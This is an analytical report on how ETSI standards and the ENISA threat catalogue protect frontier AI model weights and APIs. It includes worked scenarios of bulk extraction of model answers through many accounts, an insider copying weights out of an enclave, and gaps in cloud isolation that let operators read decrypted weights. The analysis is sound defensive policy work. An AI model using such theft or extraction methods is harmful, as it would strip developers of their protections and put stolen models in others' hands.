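The case against fixed numbers is convincing for provision 5.2.2-2, on API attacks, which is a fair test of both positions because almost every commercial developer has to deal with it. A 12-person firm that sells an invoice-reading model to 40 customers, for example, can meet the requirement cheaply by setting a modest limit on requests and watching for unusual use. A fixed limit of, say, 1,000 requests an hour per account might have been far too high for this firm and too low for a customer running hundreds of AI agents. Attackers could also have avoided it by opening more accounts.

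Two frontier developers, again invented, both limit each account to 1,000 requests an hour. An attacker wants ten million answers to train an imitation of their models. The first developer does not check whether accounts belong to the same person, so the attacker opens 500 accounts, collects 500,000 answers an hour and finishes in 20 hours. The second developer links accounts through payment details and patterns of use, and never lets the attacker keep more than five. At 5,000 answers an hour, the attack would take 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, giving the developer far more time to notice it. Both developers have applied "controls that mitigate attacks", so both conform.

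A provision could separate these two developers without setting a number for everyone if it required each to state what kind of attacker it has prepared for, estimate how much that attacker could extract before staff intervened, and test the estimate. The invoice firm could do this on a page or two, and the answer would stay current as long as the firm repeated the exercise. The arguments about small firms and ageing are good reasons to leave out fixed limits, but much weaker reasons to leave out the description of the attacker and the test.

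Provision 3.1.2 of the draft UK code required developers to write a list of attackers' motivations and the routes they might take. One techUK member considered this too burdensome and documentation-heavy, and the UK Government moved it to the implementation guide to keep the code from becoming too prescriptive. EN 304 223 therefore requires developers to analyse threats but not to document who might attack them or why.

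In January 2026, ETSI announced a further document on generative AI, TR 104 159, with "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary. Its planned subjects include deepfakes, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright. Because it is a technical report, it cannot add requirements to EN 304 223.

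## Protecting model weights under EN 304 223: the guide and the tests

Provision 5.2.1-4.2 is the only one of the standard's 72 provisions that mentions model weights. It requires "proportionate protections" for them and for confidential training data. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) gives examples of how to meet each provision. It includes useful controls for weights but does not specify how strong they need to be. ETSI has planned a specification for assessing conformity, TS 104 216, but there is no good evidence that it has been published, so assessors have no agreed test for this provision.

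### What provision 5.2.1-4.2 covers

The requirement applies only if the weights "could be confidential", which is clearly the case when a developer keeps its weights and sells access through an API. It does not apply once a developer publishes the weights. Before release, they could still be confidential, and a thief who takes them may get the model before the developer has finished testing it.

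The provision does not state what the protections should be proportionate to. A developer could weigh their cost against its own losses or against the harm a thief could do to others. ETSI's list of the risks of leaving weights unprotected includes intellectual property theft, data breaches and regulatory non-compliance, but not attacks on other people with a stolen model. A developer that relied on this list could leave such attacks out of the calculation.

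Only developers have this duty under provision 5.2.1-4.2. If a frontier developer rents computing power, copies of its weights are stored in another company's data centre. If that company also runs the model for customers, it would normally count as a system operator, so the provision would not apply to it. Two neighbouring provisions still require system operators to secure their assets and protect sensitive data, but neither mentions weights.

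The developer can close this gap through its contract with the cloud provider, as provision 5.2.2-6 recommends. ETSI advises that such contracts state who is responsible for access controls, incident response and audits. However, the guide's example for a company that offers a large model only covers reviewing the cloud provider's documentation.

### The guide and its four scenarios

The guide has 74 pages and cites more than 140 other publications. ETSI wrote it for the technical specification TS 104 223, but the provision numbers are the same in the European Standard. Under each provision, ETSI describes the related threats, suggests measures and shows how organisations in four scenarios might apply them:

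- The chatbot app runs on another company's large language model (LLM).
- The fraud-detection firm adapts a third party's model to flag suspicious payments.
- The LLM platform offers a multimodal model, which handles audio as well as text, to customers through an API.
- The open-access model comes from a small organisation and answers legal questions.

The LLM platform most resembles a frontier developer.

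These examples are not binding, but they could matter later because ETSI also intended the guide to support future standards, including specifications for assurance and certification programmes. Any specifications that reuse the examples will have the same gaps.

### Encryption, access control and alerts

Clause 6.5.7, the guide's entry for provision 5.2.1-4.2, refers readers to clause 6.5.5, on sensitive data, and contains no controls of its own. This makes some sense, because clause 6.5.5 treats model parameters, which include the weights, as sensitive data. ETSI suggests three groups of measures in that clause.

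| Scenario | Encryption | Access control | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot app | Encrypt stored chat logs and traffic with users | Give staff the least access they need to the data the chatbot retrieves | Alerts on access to that data |
| Fraud detection | Encrypt stored transactions with AES-256, and traffic with TLS 1.3 | Limit access to training data and training environments to essential staff and approved automated processes | Alerts on access to data sets, weights and configuration files |
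| LLM platform | Encrypt model files and training data in the development environment; send training data through encrypted channels | Same as fraud detection | Similar to fraud detection |
| Open-access model | Encrypt stored training data and all data transfers | Same as fraud detection | Alerts on unusually many failed access attempts and on high-volume downloads |

AES-256 is a common method of encrypting files, and TLS 1.3 is a protocol for encrypting internet traffic. The access controls combine role-based access control, which attaches permissions to a job instead of a person, with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

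Without these measures, a company's model weights would be easy to steal. But the LLM platform's encryption covers only model files in the development environment. A model in use is also on the servers that answer customers' requests, where its weights are normally unencrypted in memory. ETSI's later specification for AI computing platforms addresses protection during processing, as Help Net Security reported.

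ETSI is also less precise about encrypting the weights than about encrypting payments. It names an algorithm for the fraud-detection firm's transactions, but says the LLM platform should use "industry-standard encryption algorithms" and periodically check its settings against ISO/IEC 27001. That standard does not prescribe particular algorithms, so the company judges by its own policy whether the encryption is good enough.

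### The separate enclave

The guide's most specific advice on weights is in clause 6.5.2, on tracking and securing assets. ETSI recommends that the LLM platform keep its weights in "protected and isolated storage using a separate dedicated enclave". This recommendation comes from *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a joint paper that CISA and partner agencies issued in April 2024 for organisations running AI systems that others developed.

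"Enclave" here means storage that is cut off from the rest of the company's network and has its own access rules. In computer security, the word can also mean a protected region inside a processor. An attacker who takes over an engineer's laptop may be able to read the company's general file store, but should have no route to the enclave. How much this helps depends on who can enter the enclave and how much data can leave it, and ETSI doesn't specify either.

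A security team could easily miss this advice, because the entry for provision 5.2.1-4.2 points only to clause 6.5.5, which does not mention the enclave or list the CISA paper among its references. Someone who followed the cross-reference to learn how to protect weights would find encryption, access controls and alerts, and could reasonably stop looking.

The guide's advice on backups also complicates the use of an enclave. ETSI suggests that the LLM platform keep secure versions of its weight files and fine-tuning checkpoints so that it can recover from poisoning or unauthorised changes. This is good protection against tampering, but each extra copy gives a thief another target. ETSI does not specify whether the backups should also be kept in the enclave.

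### Copying the fraud-detection example

The guide has 18 entries for the LLM platform under Principles 5 and 6, which cover assets and infrastructure. Eleven of them refer back to the fraud-detection example, a few with additions. Some of these cross-references are harmless. Both companies need a vulnerability disclosure policy, for instance, and there is little point in describing it twice.

It works less well for access to weights. In clause 6.5.5, the fraud-detection firm restricts access to "training datasets containing sensitive customer information", but the example does not mention its model. An LLM platform that followed this example would restrict access to its training data but have no instructions for its weights. The corresponding example in clause 6.5.2 does cover models, which is another reason to read both clauses.

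The two companies' models may also differ greatly in size. A fraud-detection model might be 200 megabytes, so a thief could send it out in seconds without noticeably increasing traffic. The weights of a large language model can be thousands of times bigger, so a company that monitors the volume of its outbound traffic has a fair chance of noticing the theft. Alerts on high-volume downloads would therefore suit the LLM platform well, but ETSI suggests them only for the open-access model, whose weights are the least secret.

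The guide's advice on API attacks has a more obvious gap. The LLM platform should apply "a rate limit of X requests per minute per user" to stop customers from extracting the model's responses in bulk, but ETSI never replaces the X with a number. It does give example figures elsewhere. The chatbot company, for instance, patches critical vulnerabilities within 48 hours and moderate ones within 14 days, and the fraud-detection firm investigates when fraud signals jump by 20%.

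ETSI also suggests software that looks for sudden spikes in repetitive queries, and an API gateway that can adjust its limits. A sample limit, with an explanation of how the company chose it, would have helped, even though no single limit would suit every developer.

### The guide's answers to the six questions

The guide answers the question about controls fairly well. The table covers the material in clauses 6.5.2 and 6.5.5 that applies to the LLM platform's weights.

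| Question | Answer for the LLM platform's weights |
|---|---|
| Which asset | Stored model files; no mention of copies in the memory of servers that run the model |
| Which attacker | People without authorisation, with no description of their skills, money or starting point |
| Which control | Encryption, role-based access with multi-factor login, access logs, alerts and an isolated enclave |
| At what strength | No measure |
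| How checked | Periodic checks of encryption settings against ISO/IEC 27001 |
| When raised | No trigger linked to what the model can do |

The missing answers matter even to a developer that follows all the advice. Suppose its weights again fill 2,000 gigabytes and a lone administrator decides to steal them. His job gives him access to the enclave, so neither the encryption nor the second login step stops him. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, he can copy the whole file out in about 27 minutes, or in less than seven if he first compresses it to a quarter of its size.

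The monitoring system may not raise an alert, because administrators copy weights as part of their normal work. The guide sets no maximum response time, so an alert raised at 2 a.m. might not be read until 9 a.m., hours after the weights were gone. The daily cap in the invented specification would have stretched the theft of the compressed copy to 25 days, but the guide does not suggest a cap for the LLM platform.

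### Who could check the protections

ETSI mentions TS 104 216 in the introduction to EN 304 223 as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the standard. The specification was still in development, according to a techUK statement that Wired-Gov carried in January 2026, although the introduction refers to it in the present tense, as if it were finished. Even after it is published, developers will be free to conform to the standard without using it.

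Until it appears, nobody outside ETSI can know what passing provision 5.2.1-4.2 will require. For now, an assessor has to decide what "proportionate" means, and the provision does not require developers to record why they consider their protections proportionate. The best available evidence may be the assessment under provision 5.1.2-1, in which developers document security risks and mitigation strategies when they decide whether to create a system. For a frontier model, that assessment may predate the security measures by years.

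Companies sell independent assessments of AI products, but these may not fill the gap. In October 2026 BSI, the UK's national standards body, launched three schemes. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, one prepares high-risk biometric systems for assessment under the AI Act, and another assesses risk management using a US framework and an international standard. The third tests finished LLM applications for qualities such as correctness and toxicity, and a chatbot could score well on those even if its developer left the weights on an open server.

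### The precedent of consumer devices

ETSI followed a similar process for internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras and smart speakers. The UK government published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines in October 2018. ETSI turned it into a technical specification in February 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The test specification, TS 103 701, followed in August 2021, 14 months after the standard. With the same interval, TS 104 216 would come out in February 2027, so it is not unusual that it is still unpublished.

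Under TS 103 701, the manufacturer declares which provisions its device meets and describes how. The assessor first judges whether a device that worked as described would satisfy each provision, then tests whether the device matches the description. For example, if a provision requires factory-set passwords to differ between devices, the assessor can examine how the manufacturer generates them and compare the passwords on several devices.

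Some provisions of EN 303 645 were as vague as "proportionate protections", such as the requirement that devices use "best practice cryptography". ETSI made this testable by having assessors compare the device's methods with published catalogues of accepted cryptography and look for known practical attacks. An assessor of provision 5.2.1-4.2 would need a similar point of reference, such as a list of typical attackers with the protections that have stopped each in tests.

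The division of work could carry over to weights quite well. A developer might declare where every copy of its weights is, which attackers it has prepared for and how soon its staff would notice a theft. The assessor could compare the declared copies with the inventory that provision 5.2.1-1 requires, then log in with an ordinary researcher's account and try to fetch a dummy file. This would expose a developer whose defences were weaker than it claimed, but ETSI would also have to set a minimum to catch one that had openly prepared for too weak an attacker.

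Testing the protections around model weights also differs in practice from testing a camera. An assessor can buy a camera in a shop and take it apart, and the result applies to thousands of identical cameras. The protections around weights are inside a company's data centres and depend on staff as well as equipment. An assessor would need the developer's permission to test them, and the result could be out of date once the developer reorganised its servers.

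The precedent also suggests that legislators may make only the most basic parts of such a standard compulsory. Australia's mandatory rules for smart devices took effect on 4 March 2026 and draw on EN 303 645, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*. The UK had introduced its own mandatory rules in 2024. Both governments required only a few basic measures, on passwords, reporting of security problems and how long a device receives updates, all of which an inspector can check fairly easily. If legislators chose from EN 304 223 in the same way, they would probably pick the published vulnerability policy and the cryptographic hashes before provision 5.2.1-4.2.

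### Security testing and continuous auditing

Two other ETSI documents deal with testing and auditing. *Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) is a 32-page technical report on methods of testing AI components. Such methods are mainly used to find inputs that make a model misbehave, so they are more useful for provision 5.1.2-2, on withstanding adversarial attacks. They reveal little about protection against theft, because a model's answers don't depend on how securely its weights are stored.

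Penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break into a company's systems, is closer to what provision 5.2.1-4.2 needs. In the guide, ETSI suggests that the LLM platform use it to test the access controls and encryption of its API endpoints. The example does not cover where the company stores its weights.

The other document is ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), or TS 104 008. It comes from ETSI's committee on testing methods, not the one that wrote EN 304 223, and organisations can use it with requirements from any law, standard or contract. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) describes the procedure:

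1. The organisation collects all the requirements that apply to its AI system in a single specification.
2. It identifies the risks under headings such as accuracy, privacy and cybersecurity, and chooses measurements and thresholds for them.
3. Software gathers evidence, for example from logs and test results, and compares it with the thresholds.
4. The organisation receives an updated report on its conformity, and later cycles show whether its corrections have worked.

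A new cycle can start on a fixed date or after an event such as a model update. The provider can review the results itself or give outside auditors access to the reports and evidence.

This would keep assessments from going out of date. For instance, a developer could count the accounts that can decrypt its weights every night, and have the software report a failure when the number passes a threshold. An annual audit might miss a careless change that gave 300 people access from March to June.

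However, TS 104 008 does not set the threshold. One developer might allow five accounts and another 200, and both would receive clean reports if they stayed within their own limits. The automated evidence may also miss weaknesses that a determined attacker would find, since software can confirm that an alert exists but not that the night shift would act on it.

Help Net Security lists model parameters among the material the auditing software can examine. If the software can read the weights themselves, a thief who takes it over can read them too. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the software only hashes of the weight files, which are enough to reveal tampering.

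### The documents on generative AI

ETSI's *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (2026), or TR 104 159, came out in January, the same month ETSI promised that it would be more prescriptive where necessary. The report mostly explains harms such as misinformation, phishing and deepfakes, and offers general advice on each.

Its clause on loss of confidentiality concerns personal data and business secrets that leak during training or use. It advises developers to anonymise their models where this does not defeat the purpose, and to stop the models from disclosing confidential personal data. This advice draws on recommendations from CNIL, the French data protection authority. The clause contains no controls against weight theft.

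TR 104 159 gives more attention to indirect prompt injection than EN 304 223 does. ETSI advises organisations to keep data clean, evaluate systems before deployment, train users and install technical guardrails. An assessor could not derive a test from this advice. EN 304 223's requirement to limit an AI system's permissions is more specific.

ETSI went further in TS 104 275, a specification on deepfakes. It builds on EN 304 223 and includes test scenarios with pass and fail criteria, according to Biometric Update's *ETSI releases specification to help mitigate AI deepfake risk*. Its safeguards, such as content filters and labels, are meant to prevent misuse of a model's output and would not hinder theft of the weights. But the test format would suit TS 104 216. In a scenario for provision 5.2.1-4.2, an administrator could try to copy a dummy weight file out of the enclave, and the test would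 pass only if other staff stopped the transfer before it finished.

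## ETSI's security requirements for AI computing platforms

TS 104 033, ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (May 2026), covers copies of the weights in the memory of running servers, which ETSI's guide does not. This technical specification sets requirements for the machines that train and run models, and is intended for the people who design them. It requires platforms to keep stored models confidential and to run them in isolated environments. However, the technology that would prevent a cloud company's own administrators from accessing the weights appears mainly in non-binding annexes.

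### The platform and its threats

ETSI describes an AI computing platform as three layers. The hardware layer includes ordinary processors, memory, storage and accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs that do most of a model's arithmetic. The basic software layer sits above the hardware and includes the operating system and the hypervisor, which divides one machine into several virtual ones. The top layer contains deep learning frameworks and management software. A platform can be a single server or a cluster of servers. Customers who share a platform are called tenants.

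The list of threats comes unchanged from GR SAI 009, a group report that ETSI published in February 2023. It has 16 threats to the platform and 21 to the assets on it. Attackers might steal a model by copying it from storage, reading it from memory while it runs, or recovering it from an improperly erased disk. They might also tamper with firmware, eavesdrop on traffic or use a known software vulnerability.

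ETSI does not describe the attackers' skills, money or patience, and does not distinguish criminals from competitors or states. Under "insider manipulation" it lists tenants who give themselves extra permissions or attack other tenants. It has no entry for a dishonest employee of the company running the platform. The closest entry is a thief who is allowed near the machines and removes a disk. Like the guide, ETSI describes the harm from a stolen model as the owner's loss of intellectual property.

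The 2023 report left two of the 37 threats out of scope: physical destruction of the platform, and complete takeover through physical methods or social engineering (tricking staff). TS 104 033 has no requirements aimed specifically at either.

### What the specification requires

The table summarises the requirements and recommendations in the main text that matter most for a model's security.

| Subject | Shall | Should |
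|---|---|---|
| Access | Disable external physical interfaces after manufacture; prohibit remote access to root accounts; admit only authenticated, authorised parties | |
| Start-up | Use secure boot, which checks software before running it | |
| Stored and transmitted models | Keep them confidential | Give each tenant separate keys; check models for tampering before use |
| Models in use | Process them in secure, isolated environments | Protect the link between ordinary processors and accelerators |
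| Shared accelerators | Reserve each tenant's share for that tenant and enforce its quota | Separate tenants in hardware, not software |
| Logs | Record events involving AI assets; restrict access | Prevent changes to logs |
| Attack detection | | Monitor network traffic, intrusions and unusual behaviour in the operating system |
| Recovery | Back up system settings; resume interrupted training | Offer a safe mode that restores the platform to a normal state |

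Some of these requirements are easy to check. An assessor can try to log in remotely as root, or alter a start-up file and see whether the server still runs it.

Other requirements are harder to interpret. In the 2023 report, designers could either disable physical interfaces or control access to them. TS 104 033 makes these two separate requirements, so a designer apparently has to do both. The rules on sharing accelerators use "shall" but appear in passages labelled as examples, so a designer could argue that they only illustrate the general duty to provide isolation.

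Read literally, ETSI's recovery requirement may be too strict, because it says the platform should restore training to the moment when something went wrong. Developers save checkpoints at intervals because a chip that fails suddenly cannot save its own memory, and they lose any progress made since the last checkpoint. If a run on 10,000 accelerators saves every 30 minutes, a crash just before the next save wastes almost 5,000 accelerator-hours. But ETSI also wants platforms to shorten the "recovery point objective", the maximum acceptable loss measured in time, which implies that some loss is acceptable, though ETSI does not set a maximum.

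ETSI also applies EN 303 645, its baseline for consumer devices, to these platforms. A binding annex lists the provisions, including one on external sensors that suits a smart speaker better than a data centre, and has blank columns where designers can declare what they support. But ETSI lists EN 303 645 among the references that are not required for conformity, so it is unclear how much of it designers have to follow.

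### Encryption and the release of keys

TS 104 033 requires confidentiality for models in storage and in transit, but does not prescribe an encryption algorithm or key length. The only specific cipher appears in an example for data in transit, which uses TLS 1.3 with AES-128 (AES with a 128-bit key).

For the procedure, designers have to go back to the 2023 report, where ETSI recommends three levels of keys. Each model has its own key. A second key, which belongs to the tenant, encrypts the model's key. A third, built into the hardware at the factory, protects the tenant's key. In the simplest version, the platform releases a key as follows:

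1. An application requests a model and gives the tenant's identity.
2. The decryption module asks the security management module for the key.
3. The management module finds the key for that tenant and sends it.
4. The decryption module decrypts the model and passes it to the application.

A stricter version ties decryption to one accelerator. The management module sends the key to that accelerator in advance, and the accelerator stores it encrypted under its own hardware key. A thief who copies the model file to another machine cannot decrypt it there. TS 104 033 recommends but does not require this feature.

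Neither version requires the software that will receive the model to pass a check before the release. The platform may therefore decrypt the weights for an application that an intruder has altered, as long as it gives the right tenant identity. The management module usually runs on one of the platform's own machines, so tenants who manage their keys through it still have to trust the operator to some extent.

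### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing protects weights that a server has decrypted for use. The program that uses them runs in a part of the processor and memory that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and hypervisor.

The program's owner also needs evidence that the isolation is real, which attestation provides. The hardware hashes the software it has loaded and signs the resulting hash, called a measurement. A verifier compares the measurement with the expected value. In remote attestation, the verifier is on another machine, such as one at the developer's office, and can withhold the decryption key if the values differ.

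In an annex, ETSI describes how a platform could set up such an environment across a server and an accelerator:

1. An administrator requests the environment.
2. The management module checks the administrator's permission and the available resources.
3. The protected part of the server measures its surroundings and sets up its half of the environment.
4. The accelerator sets up the other half and sends its measurement to the server.
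5. The server verifies the measurement, using local or remote attestation.
6. If the security policy calls for it, the two sides agree on a key to encrypt the traffic between them.
7. The server tells the management module that the environment is ready.

In ETSI's example deployment, neither the root administrator nor the hypervisor administrator can enter the finished environment. This is the document's strongest protection against the operator's own staff, but ETSI does not require it. The example's steps also do not include sending proof to the tenant or making release of the model's key depend on the result.

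The binding text requires only "secure and isolated environments" that prevent unauthorised access. A cloud company that uses confidential computing could probably claim conformity, but so could one that puts each tenant in an ordinary virtual machine whose memory the hypervisor administrator can read, because it can say that the administrator is authorised. A developer's weights would be much safer with the first company.

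### Loading weights onto a rented cluster

In this hypothetical example, a developer rents 32 accelerators in four servers from a cloud company. The developer's model weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and each accelerator has 100 gigabytes of memory, so the weights need at least 20 accelerators and must be split between servers. The table shows the stages from encrypted weight file to running model to the end of the rental.

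| Step | Relevant requirement | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer encrypts the file | Tenants manage their own keys (5.2.2) | Should |
| 2. It uploads the file | Confidential transfer between authenticated parties (5.1.4.1) | Shall |
| 3. The cloud company stores it | Confidential storage (5.2.2) | Shall |
| 4. The servers start | Secure boot (5.1.3.1) | Shall |
| 5. The developer checks the servers' state remotely | None; attestation is only in an example and the annexes | |
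| 6. The platform assigns 32 accelerators | Exclusive use within a quota (5.2.4) | Shall |
| 7. The platform releases the key | Decryption only on designated accelerators (5.2.2) | Should |
| 8. A server decrypts the weights and checks them | Verification that nobody has altered the model (5.1.3.2, 5.2.2) | Should |
| 9. The weights move to the accelerators | Protected link from the ordinary processor (5.2.3) | Should |
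| 10. The servers exchange data to run the model | None specific to this traffic | |
| 11. The model answers requests | Isolated environment (5.2.3) and logs (5.1.5) | Shall |
| 12. The rental ends | None on erasing the weights | |

The required steps protect the developer fairly well against outsiders and other tenants. Someone who intercepts the upload or steals a disk gets an encrypted file. But the cloud company can meet every "shall" requirement without proving to the developer what software its servers are running. A hypervisor administrator who can read the servers' memory can copy the weights after step 8.

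The omission of step 12 is surprising because ETSI lists incomplete deletion as a threat. Under clause 5.2.2, tenants must not be able to read one another's content, which should protect leftover weights from the next customer but not from the cloud company. In its mapping to EN 304 223, ETSI links the provision on secure disposal to a "model bill of materials", a record of the data and components used to make a model. That record could help someone trace a model, but it does not delete stored weights.

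### Clusters of frontier size

ETSI's detailed procedures mostly concern one server and its attached accelerators. A frontier training run spreads a model over thousands of accelerators, which constantly exchange partial results. ETSI does not exclude such large clusters, and it notes that recovery is particularly important when training large language models.

Clause 5.1.4.1 protects data travelling to and from the platform. If the whole cluster counts as one platform, traffic between its servers is internal, and the clause does not clearly apply. The general duty to keep models confidential in transit may cover weights sent between servers, but ETSI has no specific requirement for links between accelerators or between servers. Its recommendation on internal links covers only those between ordinary processors and accelerators.

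Device-bound keys would also need some adaptation. ETSI's example binds a model to a single accelerator at an edge site, a small installation near its users. In a cluster of 20,000 accelerators, some will fail and need replacing during a long run, so the developer would need a quick way to authorise new ones. A thief might misuse that process to authorise a machine of his own.

Many of the rules on tenants would also do little for a developer that has a whole cluster to itself. Its larger worries would be its own staff and intruders who have taken over staff accounts. The ban on remote root access helps, but it still allows root access at the machine itself. The recommendation to monitor and regulate network traffic might be the most useful measure for stopping someone from copying out a large amount of data. It is the closest equivalent to the daily cap in the invented specification described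 earlier, but it sets no limit on volume.

ETSI's binding requirements on physical attacks cover the machines' ports but not building security such as guards, locks or cameras. ETSI also does not state whether an isolated environment must resist someone who attaches a probe to a server's memory.

### Changes since the 2023 report

ETSI turned some of the 2023 recommendations into requirements, including secure boot and the ban on remote root access. It also added confidential computing and the section on models in use. The 2023 report had listed theft from memory as a threat, but its main protection for a running model was separating tenants on shared accelerators.

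ETSI weakened or removed other parts. In 2023 it recommended support for remote attestation, which it now lists only as an example of how to meet the secure boot requirement. It also removed a section on system hardening, which advised designers to fix all known high-risk vulnerabilities, remove unnecessary software and separate the management network from customers' traffic. In 2023, this was the only section that ETSI said reduced the threat from known vulnerabilities. The consumer-device baseline covers software updates, which fills part of the gap if designers have to follow it.

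The change history suggests that the drafters considered a stricter text. In January 2026, they moved a clause from the main text into the annex that now describes the security components. In March, two months before publication, they replaced "shall" with "should" throughout that annex. ETSI does not explain why, but one possible reason is that a note in the annex allows companies to combine components in different ways. The annex also describes the connections between components as "not testable".

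### The Critical Security Controls

TR 104 030, ETSI's *Critical Security Controls for Effective Cyber Defence* (2025), by contrast, adds no controls specific to AI. ETSI set out to adapt an existing list of controls to AI, but concluded that they already apply "in their present form" because networked AI systems work like other computer systems. The guidance takes up two paragraphs of the nine-page technical report.

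The list comes from the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit organisation. The version ETSI (2024) published has 18 controls, each divided into specific actions called safeguards. The last control is penetration testing, which TS 104 033 does not mention. The safeguards are also sorted into three groups. The first is basic protection for every organisation, and each later group includes the earlier ones. Organisations choose a group according to their resources and risks.

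These groups set higher expectations for organisations that face greater risks, which neither EN 304 223 nor TS 104 033 does. But organisations assess themselves, and the groups don't depend on what an AI model can do. A frontier developer could reasonably choose the third group and still have no guidance on protecting weights inside an accelerator.

ETSI's argument is right about most office laptops and passwords, which need the same care in an AI company as anywhere else. It is less convincing for shared accelerators and for attackers who copy a model's behaviour by querying it. ETSI included both in TS 104 033 fourteen months later, though it recommends but does not require detecting such queries.

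### Detail that EN 304 223 lacks

Committee chair Scott Cadzow said in a statement carried by Help Net Security that the platform specification established "concrete and actionable security requirements". ETSI (2026) called it a "systematic security baseline" in its announcement. The second description fits better because a designer still has to decide how strong the isolation should be and which attackers it should stop. However, the ban on remote root access is concrete, and the isolation requirement extends protection to models in use.

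TS 104 033 does not require a platform's hardware to be certified to any assurance level, contains no test procedures, and does not raise its requirements for more capable models. An assessor could confirm that a platform has secure boot, but would need another document to decide whether the underlying hardware was good enough for a frontier model.

The mapping to EN 304 223 also omits provision 5.2.1-4.2, on proportionate protection for weights. This is consistent, because ETSI classes the platform as a system operator and the provision applies only to developers. However, developers therefore cannot use the mapping to show that a conforming platform protects their weights proportionately.

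A developer that rents computing power can make up for some of this in its contract. It could make the confidential computing annex binding, keep the decryption key on its own premises, and release the key only after remote attestation. It would also have to specify which measurements it accepts and how the provider protects traffic between servers and erases the weights when the contract ends.

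## ENISA's catalogue of threats to AI

EN 304 223 requires developers and system operators to analyse threats, but leaves them to work out what the threats are. Two ENISA sources can help. *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) catalogues 74 things that can go wrong with an AI system, and the annual threat landscape reports cover recent cyberattacks in the EU. The catalogue is a useful checklist, but it does not rank the threats or describe the attackers in enough detail to design defences against them. The headline figures in the annual reports do not show how often anyone steals a model.

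### How ENISA built the catalogue

ENISA wrote the catalogue with a working group of 15 experts from companies such as Airbus and Mastercard, universities and public authorities. ETSI was an observer. The group drew on existing specifications, white papers and research, and did not try to evaluate the assumptions in them. Its method had five steps:

1. Define the security properties the system should have. The main ones are confidentiality (only authorised people can see an asset), integrity (nobody has altered it) and availability (it works when someone needs it).
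2. Map the parts of the system and how they interact.
3. Identify the assets that need protection.
4. Identify the threats that would cause an asset to lose one of its security properties.
5. Check whether the system is vulnerable to each threat.

ENISA mostly left out the fifth step, because vulnerabilities depend on how an organisation uses AI and the catalogue covers all sectors.

For the second step, ENISA divided the life of an AI system into 12 phases. The first is defining a business goal. Four phases cover collecting and preparing data, and four more cover choosing, training, tuning and adapting a model. The last three are deployment, maintenance and an assessment of the business impact.

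The assets fall into six categories: data, models, actors (such as data scientists and cloud providers), processes, tools and computing environments, and artefacts (such as access control lists). ENISA sorted the threats into eight categories and listed some threats under several of them, so the entries in this table add up to 96.

| Threat category | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate abuse | 39 | Someone replaces a model file with a poisoned one |
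| Unintentional damage | 19 | Staff expose a model by mistake |
| Failures or malfunctions | 15 | A cloud provider's service breaks down |
| Legal | 9 | A supplier breaches its contract |
| Eavesdropping, interception and hijacking | 5 | Someone steals data in transit |
| Physical attacks | 5 | Someone damages the hardware that hosts a model |
| Outages | 2 | A communication network fails |
| Disasters | 2 | A flood destroys equipment |

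About half of the threats in ENISA's catalogue are in categories that do not need an attacker. For the rest, the possible attackers ENISA lists are cybercriminals, insiders, states, terrorists, hacktivists (who attack for a cause), competitors, and unskilled people who use attack scripts written by others.

ENISA announced the catalogue as a baseline for securing AI. "Baseline" here means a common starting point for discussion, because the catalogue sets no minimum requirements, unlike EN 304 223.

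### Before large language models

The catalogue came out in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT, and has no entries for prompt injection or jailbreaks. Many of its examples concern systems that classify images or other data. In one, an attacker adds pictures with a particular pixel pattern and the label "policeman" to the training data of a surveillance system. He later walks past the camera with a gun, wearing the pattern on his T-shirt, and the system raises no alarm.

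Much of the catalogue still applies to frontier models. Attackers can still poison training data, and a company that adapts someone else's model can inherit a backdoor from it. Other parts are more dated. For instance, ENISA treats feature selection, in which developers choose the most informative parts of their data, as a separate phase, although it notes that deep learning often skips it.

ENISA covered threats to cloud infrastructure only briefly and referred readers to its other reports for details, which is a more serious problem for frontier developers. ETSI's list of 37 threats to AI computing platforms is more useful for a developer whose weights are in a rented data centre.

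### Theft or disclosure of a model

The catalogue has an entry for data theft, but none called model theft. A developer that wants to know what ENISA recorded about threats to the secrecy of its weights has to combine several entries. These are the most relevant:

| Entry | What could happen | Property affected | Asset affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model disclosure | Information about a trained model's parameters or settings leaks | Confidentiality | Model |
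| ML model confidentiality | Someone exploits the model to reveal information about its parameters or performance | Confidentiality | Model |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone exploits the model to obtain parameter values, or to learn whether certain data was in its training set | Confidentiality, availability | Model, data |
| Insider threat | A designer or developer deliberately exposes models or data, for example for revenge or extortion | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Actors |
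| Misconfiguration or mishandling | A designer or developer exposes models or data by mistake | Confidentiality | Actors |

"Model disclosure" is the closest match in the catalogue for the theft of a complete weight file. ENISA describes it in one sentence and lists it under eavesdropping, interception and hijacking, although a thief with an administrator's password could copy the file without intercepting anything.

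The lifecycle stages could also mislead a developer. ENISA assigns "model parameters" only to the training phase, and "trained models" to training and transfer learning, in which an organisation adapts an existing model. Only the general "model" entry also covers deployment and maintenance. A developer that looked up its weights under "model parameters" might secure the training cluster but overlook the copies on the servers that handle customer requests.

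The impact column lists the affected property but not the extent of the damage. The leak of a single setting and the theft of all the weights both count as a loss of confidentiality. ENISA did not estimate how likely either event is, and stated that its list of attackers is not in order of likelihood. It left those estimates to later assessments of particular sectors.

ENISA describes state attackers as generally advanced and attackers who rely on ready-made scripts as unskilled. It does not estimate the people, money or time available to any attacker, or say how strong countermeasures should be. It called for an "AI toolbox" of protective measures, and later recommended controls in its good practices.

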